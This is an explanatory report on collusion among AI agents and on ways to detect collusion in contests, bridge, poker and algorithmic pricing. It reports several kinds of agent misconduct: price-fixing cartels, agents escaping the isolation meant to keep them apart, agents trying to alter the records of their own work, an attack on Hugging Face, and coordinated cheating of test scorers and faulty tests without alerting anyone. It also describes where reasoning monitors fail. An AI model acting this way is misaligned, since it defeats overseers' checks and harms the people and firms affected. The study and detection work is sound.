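Some of the evidence supports this. Instructions clearly affect how the models behave. Keppo and colleagues' sellers priced competitively when told to care only about the near future, and GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. In the auction experiment, the agents were told that they were purely algorithms for executing trades, which pushed them further into the role.

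Zeng and Rudzicz tested most directly whether models colluded because they were told to maximise points and survival. They removed those instructions but kept the rules and scoring. Acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and to 24% for DeepSeek-R1, so the instructions explained much of those two models' willingness to take the hints. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the secret channel every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted both tools, and none of the eight open models changed its answers. Models can therefore collude without an explicit order to maximise, although they might still infer from the scoring that they ought to win.

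An order to earn money is not enough to make a model collude. Under similar pressure to earn money, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 declined. In Andon Labs' simulations, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because it said ethics mattered more than short-term gain. When Opus 4.8 declined, it usually seemed worried about getting caught. Andon Labs tried to get Fable 5 to commit insurance fraud and failed, which would be odd if the model were merely playing a criminal. Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

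Petersson argues that the set-up resembles real life in the respect that matters. Nobody tells the agents to collude or commit fraud, but they can profit from misconduct if they get away with it, just as people can profit from tax fraud. A firm that puts an agent in charge of prices will probably also tell it to make money, so even a model that misbehaves only because it is playing a role could do the same with real customers.

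Petersson accepts that the results are ambiguous when a model believes it is in a simulation. His company now starts its simulations from the full history of a real business, such as a shop or radio station, and he says this makes models much less likely to notice that they are in a simulation. In the trial he reported, models were repeatedly given a listener's request for a song associated with the Nazis. Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A similar simulation of a real shop with a competitor across the street would show whether agents still propose price floors when they believe the customers are real.

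## AI agents that share ways to cheat on tests

AI agents taking the same test have shared answers and worked together on ways to cheat, although their developer meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. In experiments, many agents also cheated after seeing another agent do so, without any arrangement between them.

### Many copies, one test

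A developer usually tests many copies of a language model at once, each on its own task in a sealed-off computing environment. The copies don't compete with each other on a pass-or-fail test, and their shared training makes it easy for them to understand each other. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the July case for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own.

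The test in that case was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. As in a capture-the-flag contest, an agent must bring back a flag to prove that it broke into a program, but it may use only one specified security flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because their flaws cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%) in many attempts.

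### The ExploitGym case

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. Most of the agents that later colluded ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify by 13 July, about half shared information or ideas and a quarter asked for something.

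According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Impossible tasks gave agents both a motive to cheat and time to find the message board. An agent with a solvable task could finish before it found the board, and OpenAI found that agents joined more often when they were allowed to reason for longer.

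The agents bypassed the controls that isolated them and tried to alter the records of their own work, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The two investigations differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution.

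### A check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so submitting it would have been enough. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read the transcript of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way.

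An agent that had seen its flag could have passed by submitting it, but it called itself "poisoned" because it thought the transcript would expose it whatever it did next. The agents therefore spent days looking for a general way to make a false pass look genuine. On the message board, they spread this mistaken belief along with the cheat, warning newcomers not to look at their own flags.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the imagined check by 13 July. Many runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably because of something outside the agents' control. The investigators did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so they cannot say how many false passes the coalition gained.

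### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder shared its notes, and the newcomer began handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

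Projects had owners, and agents could veto a plan or ask each other to wait. When one owner stopped replying, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

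Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even with a very long run. They found it harder to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Why some agents risked their own runs

Some of the group's experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk failing its own task. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their runs while providing information that others could use.

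Their written reasoning suggests that many agreed because they thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, like a *Fortnite* player with no chance of qualifying who feeds points to a rival. They also expected the result to help many others. One agent had promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned and could "save hundreds". The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and appears to have gone ahead.

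Other agents put their own tasks first. For example, the agent that proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own version minutes before submitting because it saw little benefit and judged the risk of failing too high.

Neither the threat of punishment nor the hope of repayment explains the sacrifices, because an agent cannot be punished or repaid after its run has ended. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. Southampton's helper programs also gave up their own scores, but their designers had written them to do so.

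OpenAI attributes the cooperation partly to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official messaging tool. After the incident, it found that agents in training had occasionally improvised other channels when the tool was off, and that the training process had rewarded this. In one training run used to produce the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the model with a similar one that had never received such rewards would test it better.

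The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person, none of which did so. The agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it might email a researcher to request data, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

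### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They could not read them all, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that these agents had misled them. The quoted messages are therefore stronger evidence than the counts of what agents wanted or considered.

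The investigators estimate that they had access to slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the account relies on what OpenAI has said.

### Answers on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 4 September 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an old German wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, first posted there on 24 May, and Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 3,700 different names on the posts, but an agent could have used more than one.

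The agents had to look up the answers to a series of questions, usually five. They had plenty of time for the first question and a long break after it, but very little time for each later one, so answers that other agents had already found were valuable. Agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. This was leakage between contestants, whereas the ExploitGym agents had mostly shared research on how to fool the scorer.

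The posts are public, but much of the explanation is the discoverers' best guess. They infer that the agents were running inside OpenAI and had permission to read the internet but not to write to it. They also think OpenAI noticed and stepped in, because the posting stopped abruptly the day after visits from internet addresses linked to the company. They do not know whether the agents were in training or taking a test, and they had no access to the agents' private reasoning. It is impossible to tell from the posts alone how much the shared answers raised any agent's score, if at all.

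Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were not the ones in the ExploitGym case. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated. Fortune (2026) reported that, within days, independent researchers had found traces of similar activity on several more websites.

### Experiments on seeing a cheat

In the ExploitGym case, agents were often already looking for a way to cheat when they found each other, so the case cannot show how much the contact changed their behaviour. An experimenter can measure this by choosing which agents see a cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered each experiment's design and predictions.

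Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that one input, but the instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for four fifths of the agents in the study.

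In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated before there was any code to see, so seeing a cheat was not the only cause. Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence telling the agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

The gap between 94% and 4% may also overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. The examples came from live teammates, so teams in which nobody had cheated may have had problems on which agents were less likely to cheat anyway. A later experiment avoided this bias by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record.

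| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One planted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, compared with a 90-point gap in the live teams. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. In a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

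### Rejected cheats and warnings

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing it how to cheat. Vaid found evidence of both. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so acceptance mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated.

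Seeing an accepted cheat could influence agents even on a new problem, where the old code was no use. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

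Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted in the record. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings placed in a note above an honest agent's code in the record, rather than in chat, had almost no effect.

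To test how far a cheat could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

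The planted cheat cannot have caused all the cheating. Each network also had 64 planted honest agents and 191 live agents. At most six of the live agents (3%) could see the planted cheat at first, but 11% cheated in the first round. Seeing honest teammates fail may have contributed, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures and none did when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the task, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

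### A smaller effect across seven models

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect in a preregistered experiment with 420 teams. Each team had three agents of the same model (1,260 agents in all) and a fourth member that the researchers controlled. The agents had different coding tasks, each with a faulty test, and were told not to discuss them. The fourth member told the team that it had cheated, told the team that it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing.

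| Model | Peer silent | Peer reported the fault | Peer cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| All | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the peer's message, usually because it had written the wrong answer into its code before the peer sent it. The Claude models read the message more than 90% of the time but never cheated. DeepSeek accounts for most of the average rise in cheating after a peer cheated, and without it the rise is about half a percentage point.

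The effect was smaller than Vaid's partly because two models already cheated so often that they could hardly cheat more. The peer also only described its cheat, whereas Vaid's agents could read working code that the system had accepted.

Some agents also repeated the peer's excuse that everyone cheats on such tests. Of the agents who cheated after the peer said this, 13.7% called the practice normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% of those who cheated with a silent peer. Several described it as their team's norm. When agents were told that a human auditor would read the chat, the share who broke the rule against discussing tasks rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, though most of their posts pointed out the faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead.

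### Copying and colluding

An agent can copy a cheat without colluding. In Vaid's teams, the software automatically showed every submission to the other members, so the first cheater did not choose to share its cheat, and it gained nothing when others copied it. Copying also did not require a teammate, since 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's.

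The agents that Ozer and colleagues studied did not coordinate much either. Only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything in the chat, and none used it to agree with the peer that had cheated. Their tasks differed from the peer's, so they could copy its approach or its excuse but not its answer.

The ExploitGym agents colluded explicitly: they asked for help, accepted assignments and held each other to promises. The agents on the wiki also asked each other for answers. Each probably received its own score, and if so, they colluded too. Some of the ExploitGym agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat, whereas an agent that copies a cheat is trying to pass its own test.

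## How collusion is detected

Organisers detect collusion mainly by searching contest records for patterns that honest play rarely produces, such as near-identical answers, moves that help a rival, or success that seems to depend on hidden information. This can narrow thousands of contestants to a short list of suspects. But when few contestants collude, even a test that rarely errs can flag more innocent pairs than guilty ones, so a flag is usually grounds for investigation rather than proof of collusion.

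### Similar submissions

In a data-science contest, an organiser can compare the predictions or code that different accounts submit. A program computes a similarity score for every pair of accounts and groups those whose scores exceed a threshold.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of collusion than shared correct answers, because all good entries have most of their correct answers in common. Suppose two programs each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 820 questions but make the same mistake on only about 10. A pair that shares 80 mistakes probably has a common origin. Honest programs will share more than 10 because some questions are hard for everyone, so the organiser should compare a suspicious pair with other pairs of equally good entries.

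The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of accounts. With 1,000 accounts there are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs, so a test that flags one innocent pair in 10,000 would produce about 50 false flags. To reduce that to one false flag in every 20 such contests, the organiser would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million.

Even that calculation fails if contestants start from the same public code. If 100 people submit lightly edited copies of one published program, their entries form 4,950 near-identical pairs without any collusion. The organiser can reduce this problem by ignoring whatever the entries share with published programs. Colluders can avoid detection by adding small random changes to each entry or training a different model for each account. Forecasters who spread out their reports to win a single prize would also avoid it, because they make their entries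 different on purpose.

### How many flagged pairs are innocent

Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs of contestants collude, and a test catches 40 of them. The false-positive rate then determines how far an organiser can trust the test's flags.

| False-positive rate | Colluding pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 10 | 80% |

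With a 1% false-positive rate, an organiser who punished every flagged pair would be wrong seven times in ten, even though the test would classify 98.9% of all pairs correctly. A test that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.5% of pairs, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a flagged pair colluded.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend. The odds that a flagged pair is colluding are the odds before the test times the share of colluding pairs the test flags, divided by the share of innocent pairs it flags. The odds start at 1 to 199, and 80% divided by 1% is 80, so a flag raises them to 80 to 199, a probability of 29%. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, a 2024 paper, applies Bayesian reasoning to suspected signals in bridge and baseball.

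An organiser can improve these odds by testing pairs who are already under suspicion. If one in ten of the pairs that other players complain about is colluding, a pair flagged by the same test is 90% likely to be guilty. If a second test with the same error rates also flags a pair, the original 29% rises to 97%, provided that the two tests' mistakes are independent. Two programs that analyse the same lucky run of cards may both wrongly flag the pair.

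### Helping a partner at one's own expense

Poker players can collude without showing each other their cards. For example, one can raise whenever a partner raises, which makes it expensive for everyone else to stay in the hand. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes a way to detect collusion without first listing the forms it might take.

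Their method needs full records of play, including the private cards, and a formula that estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand. After every action, a program calculates how much each player's estimate has changed and attributes the change to whoever acted. It attributes the effect of newly dealt cards to luck. The totals go into a collusion table, such as this one for a single hand:

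| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

C won the hand, but only through luck. A's and B's actions changed their joint prospects by −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12, while the same sum is −10 for A and C and −14 for B and C. Another score measures favouritism, the difference between a player's effect on their partner and on the third player. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20, so the pair scores 33. One hand is weak evidence, so the method averages the tables over many hands and ranks all pairs by score.

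Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with identified colluders, so they created 14 programs to play a shortened form of poker. These included a strong and a weak colluding pair, whose members valued each other's winnings at 90% of their own. Others played as if the player on one side of them were a partner, which imitated poor players who accidentally help an opponent. Every possible trio of programs played a million hands.

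The researchers ranked all 91 pairs in four ways, using each of two estimating formulas with each of the two scores. Both colluding pairs were always in the top four, including the weak pair, who lost money overall and whom an investigator looking only at winnings would have missed. But the other pairs in the top four were always accidental colluders, and in three of the four rankings at least one of them outscored a genuine colluding pair. The method can therefore detect unusual helpfulness but not whether it is deliberate.

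The method also needs a great deal of data. The colluders still stood out when each trio played only 100,000 hands, which Mazrooei and colleagues compare with the 400,000 or more that many online professionals play in a year. But each pair's score was an average over games with 12 different third players, so it used about 1.2 million hands. Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way to decide whom to investigate first, not as a test of guilt.

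Other methods look for a connection between two players' actions, whoever benefits. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's:

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*)/(*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

Here *p*(*x*) is how often one player chooses action *x*, *p*(*y*) is how often the other chooses action *y*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often both happen together. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who choose independently have a mutual information of 0. If they use all three moves equally often but always match, their mutual information is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Bonjour and colleagues found that the measure could detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker.

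Honest players' actions can also be connected, for instance because both respond to the same face-up cards. Some collusion leaves no connection. If one player always plays rock and the partner always plays paper, the partner wins every time, but the mutual information between their moves is 0 because neither player's move varies.

Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) combine players' social ties with their behaviour in matches to shortlist suspected colluders for human review in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*. They stress the need to avoid false positives because friends may meet often and play in similar ways for innocent reasons.

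Colluders can also avoid detection by using moves that make sense on their own. Slany and Kienreich suspected some low-ranked programs in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma tournament of colluding, but later changed their minds. They concluded that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when simple, reasonable-looking moves trigger it.

### Screening 80,000 bridge players

Bridge partners who secretly exchange information make decisions that turn out well more often than their permitted information allows. In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan called such collusion a "major unsolved security problem" for the online game and challenged AI researchers to detect it from game records as accurately as human masters do.

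Since February 2024, the American Contract Bridge League has screened online players with a system called EDGAR, short for Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach. According to *CBCD Update* (Sealy, 2026), the league had submitted 80,521 players for screening by 30 June 2026. EDGAR gave 2,097 players a red flag, its most serious rating. The league charged or warned 2,012 of them.

EDGAR analyses the bidding and play from hundreds or thousands of deals using sets of rules called detectors, each covering one type of decision. The EDGAR Association (2023), which develops the system, gives the example of a player who makes the opening lead from a suit headed by an unsupported king. This is risky unless the player's partner holds the ace or queen. If the partner nearly always holds one of them, the player may have known. Another detector counts how often a defender's later leads give away a trick,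 judged with all four hands in view.

A single success or failure is weak evidence of collusion. According to the EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?*, EDGAR adds up the evidence from all its detectors, giving more weight to abnormal plays with spectacularly good results. It then compares how well the record fits normal play with how well it fits collusion, but does not calculate a probability of cheating. An analyst reviews the strongest cases before the league sees them.

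Weak players often make strange leads, and although some of these succeed, an honest beginner soon collects failures that count against a suspicion of cheating. ACBL District 11's *Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025) quotes the developers as saying that strange leads usually hurt an honest player. They fail about 52% of the time whatever the player's ability, while the error rate for most players' opening leads overall is below 25%. The weakest players make a strange lead about once in 40 leads, and the strongest about once in 1,700.

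A single detector can still flag an honest player who was lucky. A player who makes ten strange leads has about a 0.8% chance that at least nine will succeed. If all 80,000 players made ten, about 600 would have a record that good by luck. EDGAR therefore needs many deals and several detectors to reach a reliable result.

### What EDGAR's figures leave open

EDGAR's developers first tested each detector on small, equal groups of "known" cheaters and "known" innocent pairs. They then ran the system on thousands of pairs and investigated those it flagged by hand. This review confirmed every flag during development, but reviewers who examine the same deals as the program might be misled by the same luck. The developers do not give a false-positive rate.

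Jenkins (2024), then the league's executive director, told members in *Letter from ACBL September 2024* that EDGAR's accuracy exceeds 99.9%. If this means that fewer than one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, EDGAR could have misjudged up to about 80 of the 80,521 players. At worst, all 80 would be innocent people with red flags, or about 4% of those flagged, and at best, all would be cheats whom EDGAR missed.

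How reliable a flag is also depends on how the league chose the players. The table counts only players flagged after the league submitted their own names, not those it found through their partners. The last row is the June totals minus the February totals.

| When the league submitted the players | Players submitted | Red flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to August 2025 | 11,542 | 620 | 5.4% |
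| August 2025 to February 2026 | 39,253 | 444 | 1.1% |
| February to June 2026 | 29,726 | 119 | 0.4% |

Of the 620 players flagged in the first period, 457 had been the subject of complaints. In the second period, almost all the flagged players were ones the league had selected at random. Sealy (2026), in *ACBL BOD Update*, says that complaints dominated the overall flag rate. If EDGAR wrongly flagged one innocent player in 1,000 throughout, about 2% of the red flags in the first period would be false, compared with about 25% in the last. The real false-positive rate could be that low or lower, but the league should still demand more evidence against a player selected at random, because a flag against such a player is more likely to be false.

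The league and EDGAR's developers also describe a red flag differently. Sealy (2024), in *EDGAR Update*, defines red as cheating "beyond a Reasonable Doubt". The EDGAR Association leaves it to the organisation using the system to decide whether a result meets a standard of proof.

In a December 2024 summary quoted by ACBL District 11, Mark Friedlander of the Institute for Bridge Arbitration wrote that no one had yet used EDGAR's statistics as evidence in an arbitration. Instead, a league official had reviewed the deals and picked out dozens that suggested cheating. No accused player had been acquitted by then. Between February and July 2026, arbitrators found three pairs responsible and one not responsible.

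This approach prevents a program from deciding a case, but hand-picked deals can mislead too. An honest pair that makes a strange and lucky choice once in 50 deals will do so about 40 times in 2,000. To judge those 40 deals properly, the arbitrators also need to know how often the pair's strange choices failed, which EDGAR's detectors count.

Most flagged players never reach arbitration, and those who accept a penalty have not necessarily confessed. By June 2026, 1,133 players had received fast-track penalties and 665 warnings, while 52 cases were listed under arbitration. Ray Yuenger, a league member whose articles ACBL District 11 summarises, argues that the costs and the risk of a heavier penalty discourage players from contesting a charge. Friedlander replies that the $900 filing fee does not seem to be a problem and that only one player had claimed to be unable to afford it.

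Before EDGAR, Zeckhauser recommended that computers select cases for investigation and people make the final judgment. He also proposed comparing how well a pair bids and defends with how well it plays as declarer. Secret information from the partner doesn't help a declarer, who can already see the partner's hand. An expert should do well in all three, whereas a cheat may do suspiciously well only in bidding and defence.

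Investigators can also compare suspects with honest players. An article from the online bridge platform BBO describes how an expert measured how often honest volunteers' opening leads succeeded over tens of thousands of hands. The volunteers' success rates closely matched their grades in the English rating system. A suspect who led much better than the strongest volunteers therefore deserved investigation, although, according to the article, not everyone with unusually successful leads is cheating.

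Players who cheat only occasionally are hard to detect with any of these methods. In *Bridge in North America*, a forum thread started by jillybean (2025), one player observed that a pair who cheat a little look like a pair with slightly better luck than average. Suppose honest players' opening leads succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,000 leads, luck gives that rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. A pair who raise their rate to 90% by cheating are about 11 standard deviations above the honest average, but a pair who raise it to 76.5% are only 1.1 above it, and about one honest pair in seven does at least as well by luck.

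The league has screened everyone who played online up to 1 February 2024, but ACBL (2026) still calls player complaints "an essential tool" for identifying misconduct.

### Auditing a pricing algorithm's regret

Regulators can seldom test a pricing algorithm by forcing a price cut, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that uses a seller's own records. The test measures regret, the profit the seller lost by not following the best alternative policy.

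The regulator groups periods by the price the seller charged. For each group, it estimates how much more the seller would have earned at a different price, given what rivals were charging at the time. Regret is the average of this shortfall across all the groups. A seller with little regret passes, because its prices were close to the best response to the market it faced.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers charging the competitive price of 1.47 have no regret, since neither could earn more that period by changing its price. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns 0.337 but could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so its regret is 0.075 per period, or 22% of profit. A colluding seller passes up that gain because it expects retaliation. The audit takes the rival's prices as given, so the forgone gain still counts as regret.

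A failed audit does not prove collusion, because a program would fail whether it failed to find a profitable price cut or avoided one to prevent a price war.

Some high prices also pass the audit. A seller that charges 1.66 because its rival always charges 1.92 has no regret, so only an audit of the rival would find a problem. Sellers can also pass by exaggerating their costs. The true cost in this market is 1 per unit, but if both sellers claimed about 1.53, charging the monopoly price of 1.92 would look like each seller's best response to the other's price. The regulator therefore needs independent evidence of costs.

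The audit also requires an estimate of how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. This estimate comes from algorithms that sometimes try other prices and record how likely they were to choose each one. A seller that never varies its price provides little evidence about sales at other prices.

### Reading AI agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators evidence they rarely have about people. In the ExploitGym case, many agents wrote that they knew they were breaking the rules. Lee and Park asked in *Faithful yet Collusive* (September 2026) whether such reasoning would reliably expose sellers that keep prices high.

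Nine language models each competed against a copy of themselves for 300 rounds in the market from Calvano's study. Eight of the models also played in groups of three. Some prompts emphasised long-run profit, and others added that a lower price might attract customers.

Lee and Park then compared each model's reasoning with its behaviour in two ways. For the two-seller games, they had another language model list the causes that the seller mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its own, and used statistical tests to look for the same connections in the record of prices, sales and profits. They also classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by the words it contained, and compared this with whether the seller priced below, above or close to its rival's last price.

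These are the results for the four models whose average profit exceeded the competitive level:

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Agreement on causes (1 = perfect) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
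| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The last two columns are for two sellers. GPT-5 described the causes of its prices more faithfully than any other model, but its profits were well above the competitive level. An auditor who looked only for unfaithful reasoning would have had little reason to investigate GPT-5. Across the nine models, agreement on causes had no clear relationship with profit gain, although nine models are too few to rule one out.

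Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. The paper's full title goes further and says that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, but the results do not show this. The two Claude models said they intended to cooperate and did so, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified their coordination from the reasoning alone. The study also did not test a monitor whose job was to find collusion, which would require giving the monitor reasoning from both colluding and competing sellers and counting its correct and false alarms.

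The measures also work poorly on a stable cartel. In a representative three-seller game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, statistical tests cannot identify what moves them, even if each seller is watching its rivals as closely as its stated reasoning indicates. The model's low score for agreement on causes may therefore partly reflect steady prices rather than misleading reasoning. The measure of intent also classes two sellers who keep charging the same high price as neutral, because neither prices above the other.

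Lee and Park suggest auditing prices directly and asking a model how it would respond to hypothetical moves by a competitor. They warn that a model might change its reasoning if it recognises the question as a test.

Agents may also hide their coordination from anyone who reads their messages. *Detecting collusion through multi-agent interpretability*, an article on LessWrong, describes how to look for it in the models' internal activity instead. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple formula, to recognise activity that accompanies deception, then combine the readings from a group of agents to look for signs of collusion. The article proposes five ways to do this and introduces NARCBench, a set of test cases. Different kinds of collusion leave different patterns, so a method that detects coded messages may miss agents who coordinate their votes. Investigators also need access to every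 model's internal activity, which a company's rivals and most contest organisers do not have.

### From a flag to proof

A flag becomes much stronger evidence if it leads to a prediction that proves correct on new data, as when the bridge investigators tested a suspected code on matches its discoverer had not used. The prediction should specify which contestants will help each other, in what circumstances, and what result would count against the suspicion.

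After screening many contestants for collusion, the organiser needs fresh data to test the suspects, because the search also picks out pairs that were merely lucky. Among 10,000 honest pairs whose scores vary only by chance, the highest score will be nearly four standard deviations above average. If the organiser tests that pair again, its expected score is average, and it has only about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above average. A pair that keeps colluding should continue to stand out.

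Colluders may stop once they know someone is watching. The excess of wins in sumo disappeared during tournaments when the media were reporting allegations of rigging. An organiser can avoid this problem by setting aside some of the records before starting the search, or by collecting new data before telling the suspects.

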